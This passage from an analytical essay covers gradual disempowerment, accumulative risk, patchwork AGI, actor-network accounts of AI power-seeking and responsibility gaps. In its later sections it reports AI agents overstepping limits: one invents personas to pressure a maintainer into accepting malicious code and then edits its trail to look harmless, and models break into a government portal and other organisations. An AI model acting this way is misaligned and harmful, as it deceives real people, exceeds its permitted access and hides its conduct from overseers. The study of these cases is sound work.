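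Critch's companies become dangerous once they no longer need human workers or customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to culture and the state as well as the economy. The title refers to people losing influence as AI replaces them, without any coordinated takeover.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. Institutions also have to treat people tolerably well because they depend on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate influence, although it is easy to overlook because it has never gone away.

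For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. People can buy coffee mainly because someone pays them to work. If AI systems do the work, the money will go elsewhere, and producers will make things for whoever receives it.

Culture depends on people to spread it, so an ideology that ruins the community that believes in it tends to disappear along with the community, which limits the damage. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on, an idea could flourish while harming people. A small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other developers' models can now take on the character after a few lines of prompting.

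States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that knows this has to be careful. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A government with automated police and an income from AI companies would have even less reason to listen to its citizens.

These three systems might keep one another in check, but they can also influence one another in harmful ways, as when the tobacco industry spent decades shaping both laws and attitudes. Even a successful fix in one system can shift the problem to another. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Households can spend again, so the economy serves them better. But the state now gets its revenue from a few companies, and citizens lose some of their political power because they depend on the state for their income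 and can no longer put pressure on it by withholding their labour and taxes.

The agents in this account are managers, officials and consumers who respond to local incentives. No AI system needs misaligned goals, since each could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted. The early stages, in which people grow richer in absolute terms but their share of influence shrinks, seem quite plausible. The later stages, in which people struggle to survive, need more assumptions. For example, AI companies might bid up the prices of scarce resources such as land and energy. If those prices tripled while people's incomes doubled, people could afford a third less of both. They would also have to lose the political means to stop this.

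Kulveit and colleagues suggest slowing the process by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems can own. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more there is to gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may become less competitive. They also suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at the speed of the systems replacing them. This resembles the hope that aligned systems will help people coordinate, though a large company could presumably afford better delegates than its customers. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

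### Small harms that add up

A slow loss of influence need not end in a crash, but under the accumulative hypothesis of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), many lesser harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, her paper, contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly.

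Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040. Fabricated evidence has made public debate almost impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch nearly everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Researchers usually classify such harms as social or ethical risks and discuss them separately from existential ones. She argues that this separation hides how they interact.

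Suppose a society collapses when its accumulated damage reaches 20 points. Each shock does 3 points of damage, and the society repairs 2 before the next. The eighteenth shock will destroy it, although that shock is no worse than the first. If it repaired all 3 points each time, it could survive any number of such shocks.

In this account, the people who cause the harm include criminals, propagandists and careless companies, but none of them needs to intend the collapse, and no AI system needs a goal of its own. Anything that speeds up recovery, or stops one failure from causing the next, would therefore help. For example, a power grid that keeps running when the banks are offline is useful whatever caused the outage. But nobody knows how much more damage society can take before it collapses. Kasirzadeh lists ways to estimate such thresholds, including historical trends and expert judgement,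 but leaves the estimates to other work.

### General intelligence from limited parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Safety researchers usually expect it to come from one developer, who could test it before releasing it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general intelligence instead first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

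Several agents could, for example, produce a financial report together. One divides up the job, another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first then combines the results. If agents can find and hire one another through shared communication standards, the range of tasks they can do together may grow gradually, or jump when someone introduces a better coordinator. People might also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the objectives.

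Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think such a network might become a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, or might work more like a market, in which traders produce a result that none of them chose. The network could cause harm even if no agent had misaligned goals, because the agents could fail to coordinate. But the hypothesis is about ability, and a very capable network isn't necessarily dangerous. The danger is that it could become capable without anyone noticing, since nobody would be responsible for testing it as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that routinely complete tasks no member could do alone.

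Part of their case is out of date. They pointed out that most models couldn't complete software tasks that would take a person three hours, but single models have since completed much longer ones. AGI may well come from one developer after all. The same safeguards would still be useful if several such systems interacted.

The safeguards come in four layers: the rules of the market in which agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would work in a closed environment, and a person would approve their outputs before these affected anything outside. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a failure in one layer must be largely independent of failures in the others. This is hard to achieve if copies of one model, with the same weaknesses, do both the trading and the monitoring. Separate sandboxes also failed to keep agents apart at OpenAI, where a shared software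 store was enough to connect them.

### Resistance and conflict

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual scenarios are implausible because the people in them mostly adapt, worry and lose. He concentrates on Kulveit and colleagues and on Kasirzadeh, and objects that they count only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the conflict and political mobilisation that have usually accompanied disruptive technology.

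English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better able to organise. He imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI facing another that AI has displaced. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe a global and permanent loss of influence.

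The scenarios do include some resistance. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but governments respond by increasing surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and expect automated security forces to suppress it. In one of Critch's versions, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments find that they could do so only through civil war. These authors assume that resistance would fail, and Jedlička is right that they do little to show that it would.

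But his historical examples don't show that it will succeed. By his own account, the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues could add that screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts, and that the same strike would do a studio little harm once software wrote the scripts.

Jedlička's best answer is that people may react before superintelligent AI exists. He uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that people bring about because they expect such AI. In a bank run, customers make a bank fail because they expect it to. People who expect to lose their influence could instead prevent the loss by acting while employers and governments still need them. But they would have to agree on what is coming, and Jedlička points out that even the experts disagree widely. He also concedes that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power,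 and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before any upheaval.

### What would count as evidence

Wages and economic growth, two of the most obvious statistics to check, are poor tests for gradual disempowerment. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. They also expect strong economic growth. Rising wages and growth are therefore compatible with gradual disempowerment, but we would also see them if AI were simply making people more productive.

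Kulveit and colleagues propose more specific measures, including AI's share of national income, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular content that people create. These would show how much AI is doing, but a firm can delegate a great deal and remain in control. Better tests would look at what happens when people try to change course:

| Trend | Evidence for gradual disempowerment | Evidence against |
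|---|---|---|
| Income from work | Labour's share falls far below 60%, and household spending falls with it | Labour's share holds steady as AI takes over more tasks |
| Taxes | As AI profits replace wages as a source of revenue, governments respond less to voters | The source of revenue changes, but governments respond as before |
| Rules on AI | Strict countries loosen their rules or fall behind | Strict countries keep their rules and their place in the world economy |
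| Resistance | Strikes and protests win less and less | They win protections that last after employers could do without the workers |
| Delegated decisions | Organisations want to take decisions back but can't | They take decisions back when the results are bad |

No single row would settle the matter. Labour's share of income can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and the evidence for the row on resistance may arrive too late to be useful.

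Organisations can test the last row now. Christiano imagined military leaders who give an order and discover that their automated forces ignore it. A benefits office could look for a milder version by making its decisions without AI for one week a year. If the staff could no longer make those decisions, or no longer understood the rules they were applying, the office would have lost some control even if every AI system had worked as intended.

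## How could an AI system gain influence by enlisting people and institutions?

Arguments about power-seeking concern an AI system that tries to take control of decisions, although an office can also lose control of its decisions without any system trying to take it. A system that did try would need help, because it runs on other people's computers and someone has to open accounts for it, approve its work and pay its bills. Actor-network theory has a detailed account, based on a study of shellfish, of how one party gets others to provide this kind of help.

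### Three biologists and a bay of scallops

*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows three marine biologists who wanted to stop the decline of scallops in St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany. Fishing, starfish and hard winters had almost wiped out the stock at nearby Brest. In Japan the biologists had seen scallop larvae attach to collectors, net bags that hang in the sea and shelter them until they are big enough to live on the seabed. Nobody knew whether larvae of the French species would also attach.

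Callon used the word "translation" for the way the biologists drew others into their project. He divided it into four steps, which can overlap:

1. In problematisation, the biologists defined what everyone else wanted. The fishermen wanted a secure income, other scientists wanted knowledge, and the scallops "wanted" to survive. Each could supposedly get it only by finding out how larvae attach themselves, which made the biologists' research an "obligatory passage point".
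2. In interessement, from the Latin for being in between, they put something between their intended allies and whatever might pull them away. The collectors kept larvae away from starfish, currents and dredges. For the fishermen and scientists, the biologists relied on meetings, papers and graphs of the falling stock.
3. In enrolment, the others accepted their roles, often after bargaining. The biologists moved the collectors and tried different materials to suit the larvae. Their colleagues accepted the results on condition that the biologists credited earlier work. The fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.
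4. In mobilisation, a few came to stand for many. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates represented the fishermen. At a meeting in Brest in November 1974, three people could speak for scallops, fishermen and experts alike.

The project then failed. In the following years the collectors stayed empty. The young scallops from the first year were growing in a protected part of the bay, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen went in and took them. The biologists' colleagues and funders also began to have doubts. The biologists had won the delegates' consent easily, but it did not bind the people the delegates represented.

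Callon deliberately described the larvae and the fishermen in the same words, calling both dissidents. This makes it easy to see that the project depended on both, but it hides a difference that matters to anyone who wants to repair or stop such a project. The biologists responded by changing the collectors and starting a campaign to inform the fishermen, who, unlike the larvae, could be influenced by information.

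### Power as other people's compliance

Latour (1986), in *The power of associations*, started from the paradox that a ruler who merely has power does nothing with it, and when he exerts it, other people do the acting. He concluded that power results from their actions rather than causing them. In his view, a successful order spreads because each person in the chain passes it on to serve their own projects, sometimes changing it on the way, and not because its source gave it momentum. For example, a manager might enforce a safety rule because the insurer asks for records, while night-shift workers follow it because it gives them a longer break. If they lose the break, they may stop following the rule.

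Latour and Callon (1981), in *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*, had already asked how some actors become so much larger than others. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, a sovereign whom many people authorise to act in their name. Latour and Callon did not want to assume that a state or a company is a different kind of thing from a person. *Networks*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, quotes their complaint that sociologists "change their framework of analysis" when they move between large and small actors. In their account, an actor grows by coming to speak for others and stays large only while they go along with it. The three biologists were large in this sense in November 1974 but had become much smaller after that Christmas Eve.

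An AI system could become influential without owning much or outthinking everyone if enough people let it speak or decide for them. How secure its influence was would depend on their reasons for doing so as well as on the system's abilities.

### Power-seeking without a takeover

*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the journal Thesis Eleven, applies the term "power-seeking", from the literature on AI risk, to non-human actors in general. An actor has power if it can act, affect things strongly or control others. It seeks power if it tends to extend its current activities in ways that would give it more power later. The article's examples include chatbots, missiles and draft laws.

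This definition partly addresses a problem in actor-network theory. Latour identifies actors by the visible traces of their effects. A future that may never happen leaves no traces, yet investors and regulators routinely act on predictions about it. The article therefore lets researchers ask what an actor's present behaviour implies about the power it might gain.

Chatbot developers say that better versions will need more data and computing power, so each chatbot belongs to a network that constantly has to grow. The chatbot holds people's attention by agreeing with them, imitating friendship and remembering what they have told it, and their conversations provide more data. The article cites research in which people considered flattering chatbots more moral and trustworthy than less flattering ones. This flattery looks like what Callon calls interessement, because a companion that always agrees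 can come between a user and friends who sometimes disagree.

The article rejects takeover scenarios. It compares the superintelligent agent in Bostrom's work to the gods, demons and wizards of older stories, whose powers are exaggerated versions of human ones. It points out that organisations with ties to AI companies paid for much of the research on power-seeking. It dismisses the blackmail in Anthropic's tests as text that the prompt invited, with no motive behind it.

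The funding is a good reason to check the arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them. Carlsmith's argument requires a system that plans and understands what power would do for it, and a system could do both without being conscious or resembling a demon. The article's own definition is also hard to test, because it doesn't say what a chatbot would have to do to count as not seeking power. If a company could turn off the chatbot's flattery with one setting, and would do so as soon as the flattery lost money, the company seems to be seeking power through the chatbot.

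### Who enlisted whom?

The same doubt arises about Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey that posts on the social network X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and its posts later promoted a joke cryptocurrency that someone else created. The chatbot appeared to have recruited backers and made them richer.

The four steps fit the case loosely. Anyone who held the currency stood to gain if others bought it, so they had a reason to repeat what the bot wrote. This resembles Latour's chain, in which people pass something on for their own reasons. The holders would probably stop supporting the bot once the price fell or people tired of the joke.

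Mobilisation is harder to find, and it may run in the opposite direction. The biologists became influential by speaking for the scallops, which could not speak for themselves. In this respect, Truth Terminal resembles the scallops, and its creator, Ayrey, resembles the biologists. The bot produced plenty of text, but people had to explain to one another what its posts meant and why they mattered.

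*Eldritch Technics* (Mitew, 2025) uses actor-network theory to argue that the bot's apparent autonomy comes from relations among its creator, its training data, other AI models, users and hardware. Mitew doesn't think this is the whole explanation, and he also attributes to the bot strategic adaptation, resistance to containment, and hidden capacities that go beyond its relations with others. But the paper reports no test that would separate the bot's contribution from that of the people around it. Someone could run one by secretly replacing the model, or by having a person write posts in the same style. If the followers and the money kept coming, the original model would have done little of the enlisting.

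### The maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a clearer case of an AI system trying to enlist someone. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of hacking challenges using seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

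In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people, and posed as them to press one maintainer for approval. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. AISI found no evidence that the incident caused harm.

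The agent had to make approval look like part of the maintainer's ordinary work, which corresponds to problematisation. The invented supporters were a form of interessement, since their pressure could have come between the maintainer and their doubts. They were also a counterfeit of mobilisation, because they represented nobody, unlike the hundred larvae, which belonged to a real population of scallops. Invented supporters can't desert, but they are useless against someone who judges the code and ignores how many people recommend it.

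AISI's main explanation is that the agent was trying to finish its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The faulty prompt can't be the full explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had specifically told it to leave real people alone. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is also uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can seek human cooperation to complete an assigned task, but not that it wants influence after the task ends.

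The choice of model seems to have mattered. Mythos 5, with 43 runs, took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 35 runs, took the other two, both in the same run. But most of the 17 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so this comparison is weaker than it looks.

### Where influence can be blocked

The risk literature mostly treats power as something an agent acquires, such as money, computing resources or copies of itself. This suggests stopping the agent early, because once it has enough of these things, it may be too late. Developers can train models not to seek power and test whether they do, and the firms that use the models can withhold keys, accounts and money from them.

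If an AI system's power comes from people's compliance, its opponents have more opportunities to resist it, because the people it relies on can stop cooperating later. Useful measures would then make it easier to refuse or leave. Staff need to be able to question a system's requests without risking their jobs, customers need another supplier, and everyone needs a way to check whether a supporter is a real person.

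The protection this gives depends on how many people a plan needs, and for how long. Suppose a plan needs five people to cooperate every month for a year, and each has a 95% chance of cooperating in any month. The chance that nobody drops out is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If a plan instead needs approval from only one of 50 maintainers, and each has a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Ordinary human unreliability is a good defence against the first plan but not the second. The maintainer's refusal was fortunate, but AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

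Some compliance also never has to be renewed. Latour himself drew attention to materials and documents, which can link people for longer than any single interaction. If the maintainer had approved the harmful code, it could have kept running on other people's computers without another decision from anyone. A copied password or an irreversible payment also turns a moment's cooperation into something very much like a possession. Both accounts support the same precautions in these cases, such as requiring a second person's approval or a delay during which someone can undo the action. Railway, for example, delays deletions by 48 hours.

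### When the recruits are AI systems

The AISI agents also tried to enlist other AI systems. In the attempt on the open-source project, the agent sent messages meant to persuade people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used.

This recruitment took much less work than the biologists had to do. The later agents already had to solve the same challenge, so it was enough to leave something useful where they would find it. Nobody had to convince them that supporting someone else's project would serve their own interests.

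The attack on Hugging Face is a clearer case. Its coordinators did, in one sense, need such recruits to keep complying, because they depended on volunteers for risky experiments. This fits Latour's description well, but the few refusals did not stop the attack.

Copies of one model also make the earlier calculation much less reassuring. If five copies replace the five people, and a tendency in their shared weights settles whether they all cooperate, then a 95% chance of cooperation gives the plan a 95% chance of lasting the year. Real copies fall somewhere between these two cases, because their behaviour varies from run to run. But if one copy drops out, another can replace it at once.

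Callon assumes that recruits have other ties, which the recruiter has to weaken. For an AI agent, these ties are its training and its user's instructions, and an outside message can sometimes override the instructions. The limits on what the agent is permitted to do still apply after someone recruits it, so it is safer to rely on them than on its willingness to refuse.

The developer can also deactivate the model and so end the cooperation of every copy at once, which no fishermen's delegate could do to the fishermen. This is a great advantage only if the developer knows what is happening, and OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until it was over.

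The Mythos 5 agent still needed a human's approval. If the project had left approvals to a coding agent running on the same model, the Mythos 5 agent might not have needed to invent supporters.

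## Who is responsible when many people and systems contribute to a harm?

Suppose the maintainer had approved the Mythos 5 agent's code and the code had damaged someone's computer. The victim could have blamed Anthropic for training the model, AISI for running it with the misuse filters off, or the maintainer for approving the code. Each could have blamed the others and could also have said that nobody expected an agent to invent people, but these two excuses call for different remedies.

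### Too many contributors, or nobody who could have known

In a 1980 article on public officials, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one responsible for the result. The deletion at the dental software firm raises a similar problem, because everyone who contributed to it can truthfully say that they did little and knew nothing about what the others did.

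The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996. Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She named three further barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies that own software disclaim liability for it.

When many people and systems contribute to a harm, somebody usually could have prevented it. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with learning machines there may be no such person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises his argument: manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but they can't foresee or control what a learning machine will do, so society must either ban the machine or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what it does.

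Both problems can arise in one case. Krook writes about AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms. A user might ask an agent to recover a debt, and the agent might pay one person to photograph a house, another to collect a key and a third to carry out a box. Each helper would have done an innocent errand, and the user may not have expected a burglary. Krook points out that the agent can't be guilty either, since the law doesn't regard it as a person with a mind.

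Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divided the gap into four:

- a culpability gap, when nobody deserves blame or punishment for a harm;
- a moral accountability gap, when the people involved can't explain to others what they did and why;
- a public accountability gap, when citizens can't get an explanation from the authorities;
- an active responsibility gap, when people don't know or can't meet their duties to prevent harm.

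Compensation closes none of these by itself. A victim may get a cheque and still not learn what happened.

### The person nearest the controls

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and she argued that a human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. One of her cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open while a control-room light suggested it had closed, but much of the blame fell on the operators.

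In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had some responsibility, because watching the road was her job. But federal investigators criticised Uber's safety culture, and the firm had designed a job that required a person to stay alert while doing almost nothing. An engineer who approves a coding agent's commands all day is in a similar position.

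### Is there really a gap?

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises the debate over whether AI creates responsibility gaps. Daniel Tigard denied that it does, and proposed a forward-looking responsibility to put things right. Peter Königs questioned whether such gaps would be a problem if they did exist.

The sceptics are right about many cases. Someone who lets a large dog run loose can predict that it might bite, even without knowing whom. A developer that knows a system is unpredictable has likewise chosen to take a risk, and others can blame it for that choice. This reply is weaker when the developer took every sensible precaution and the harm was still enormous. The developer then deserves little blame, although many people will want to see someone punished. John Danaher called this mismatch a retribution gap.

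The law can require someone to pay without settling who deserves blame. Under strict liability, a company pays for certain harms even if it was careful, so Matthias's point about foresight doesn't affect the victim's claim. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work. Vicarious liability is hard to extend to AI agents because they can't commit a legal wrong. A court would need a substitute test, such as whether a human employee who ran the same command would have been negligent.

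Courts can also address harms with many contributors through joint and several liability. Suppose a patient is owed €100,000 for an injury, and a court finds a clinic 60% responsible, a software developer 30% and a hosting company 10%, but the clinic is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the patient gets €40,000. If they are jointly and severally liable, she can collect the full €100,000 from the developer, which can then try to recover part of it from the others. Joint and several liability therefore moves the risk that one contributor can't pay from the victim to the other contributors.

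Finally, the law can treat the organisation itself as responsible. This is easiest to justify when a company is a group agent, with a procedure for forming its own view. But a court can also hold a badly organised company liable, which prevents companies from using disorganisation as a defence.

### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that above a certain level of AI autonomy, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. Their theorem is about groups of people and AI agents in which at least one feedback loop runs through both. For example, a physician corrects a diagnostic program, whose next output changes what the physician does. They require a division of responsibility to meet four conditions:

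- nobody bears responsibility for an outcome they did not affect;
- nobody's share is larger than the probability that the outcome would follow, given what they knew and did;
- at least one share is more than negligible;
- the shares add up to 100%.

They score each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score among the AI agents in the loop and *n* the number of members, human and artificial. They argue that some outcomes depend only on the loop, and that no member can foresee these with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

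Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

In their example of automated trading, the smallest loop has three members. If Λ is 0.7, each can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so at least 10% belongs to nobody. In their hospital example, Λ is only 0.175, so the limits add up to 247.5%, more than enough to cover all of the responsibility. The proof also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a human would want and what the agent chooses independently, and that the loop settles into a stable state.

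The limit on shares works poorly for real organisations. Suppose a drunk driver has a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone on the way home, and kills someone. Under the second condition, the driver could bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility, and the rest would go unassigned even though no AI was involved. The test in negligence law is instead whether a reasonable person would have guarded against the risk, and a reasonable person guards against many unlikely harms.

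The step from autonomy to foresight is also doubtful. A supervisor may have no idea which commands a coding agent will run but be nearly certain that one of them will break something. A formula in the paper's appendix allows for this by including how likely the outcome was anyway, but the theorem's bound leaves that likelihood out.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that below the threshold an acceptable division always exists. This requires the members' foresight to add up to at least 100%, an assumption they take from a legal theory of causation and do not derive from their model. They tested the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups but acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent.

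The theorem also has the odd consequence that adding people to a decision makes responsibility easier to allocate, since the threshold rises from 0.67 for a loop of three to 0.9 for a loop of ten. Thompson worried that adding people would make it harder.

Most importantly, the model includes people and AI agents but no companies. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility result no longer holds if a group can bear responsibility together, and courts already allow this when they hold a company liable. The theorem is a reasonable argument against dividing all responsibility among individuals according to what each foresaw, but it doesn't show that highly autonomous AI makes accountability impossible.

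### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was for internal use and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, says the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

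OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its later public statement, as IT-Online reports it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. In both, OpenAI said that the model did not access patients' records.

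On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee. He said the models had accessed government sites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's report. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes his explanation for the email, that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

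| Who | What they contributed | How they answered for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ran the model without full safeguards; waited about four weeks after documenting the breach, then wrote to a general address | Apologised, added network restrictions and monitoring, and promised to report sooner |
| The model | Looked for another way in when it couldn't get the figures | It can't be punished or pay compensation |
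| Services Australia | Ran a portal that let an outsider run commands without a password; was slow to pass on the warning | Investigated and tightened security; a government review recommended clearer rules for reporting |
| Australian lawmakers | Had left it to AI companies to decide whether to report such breaches | Plan to introduce a bill in 2027 |

This was mostly a problem of many hands, with only a small element of Matthias's gap. Nobody could have predicted that a question about skin medicines would lead to this portal. But by late May an OpenAI team had seen other agents in training use the internet in forbidden ways, so the company had reason to expect that some agent would get somewhere it shouldn't. Control was also possible. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitored training runs in real time, which had let it warn the New South Wales government of another breach within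 48 hours.

There was also a public accountability gap, which the model's opacity doesn't fully explain. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government published the 18 recommendations of its review but not the findings.

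### Breaches during tests

Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A harmful software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

The word "misconfigured" may be accurate, but it doesn't identify who was at fault. Someone chose the settings, someone should have checked them, and someone decided to let a model trained to hack run before they were checked. In Nissenbaum's account, the word "bug" obscures responsibility in much the same way. "Misconfigured" also leaves out the model, though the harm would not have occurred unless the model attacked what it could reach.

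Hiring a contractor to run the test would involve another company in any harm. The developer knows most about what the model tends to do, while the contractor knows most about the test environment, so each can blame the other for the gaps in its own knowledge. A contract can settle which of them pays, but it doesn't bind the organisation that the model broke into, which never agreed to it. That organisation would do best if it could claim from either company.

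AISI's tests raise the same question, but with a public body in the contractor's role. AISI took responsibility for its part by publishing a report that described its own faulty prompt.

### What the law does now

Existing law treats AI agents as things that people and companies use. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline's defence implied that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue about causation and foreseeability.

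The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the person has shown that it is likely. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it.

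The directive also brings back part of the responsibility gap, because a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. The dental clinics could not have used it to recover the value of their bookings. It would not have covered a breach like the one at Services Australia either, because OpenAI never put that model on the market and nobody was injured. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault.

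Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind. Australia's criminal code lets courts attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but this would be hard to prove for a breach that OpenAI calls unintentional. The Australian review therefore asked the government to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. British law has had one for bribery since 2011, and companies can defend themselves by showing that they had adequate procedures. Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, expects that prosecutors would have to show that an AI company failed to take reasonable precautions, ignored warning signs or breached a clear duty. This approach suits harms to which many people contribute, because the company can be guilty even if no single employee is.

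The offence is still only an option. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government has promised compulsory reporting and a regulator that can impose penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, a less reliable repost, reports that OpenAI is not expected to face penalties and that the prime minister called the breach minor.

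### How either picture can excuse or assign blame

A company can use the agent picture to blame its model, as Air Canada in effect did, and others sometimes do this on the company's behalf. The Australian government's announcement called the intruder "a rogue AI agent", which helps a developer because it suggests an employee who ignored orders. But if the model really has a tendency to get round obstacles, the agent picture also gives a reason to hold the developer responsible, because only the developer could have trained the tendency out, and it is present wherever the model runs. After the first known incident, the developer also knows of the danger, like the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone.

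The network picture gives a company a different way to avoid responsibility, by listing so many contributors that its own share looks small. Kwon's advice that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites was sound, but it came from the company whose model had broken into one. Used more carefully, the network picture helps investigators find people the agent picture leaves out, such as the manager who didn't replace a reviewer. Investigators can then ask what each contributor knew, what they could have changed, and what they would have had to give up to do so.

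That last inquiry is much easier if the firm assigned duties before anything went wrong, but people must also be able to carry them out. A firm can make one engineer responsible for every command its coding agent runs, but if she has to approve 400 of them a day, the firm has only decided in advance whom to blame, because she can't check that many carefully.

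## How do firms deploy AI agents, and do people stay in control?

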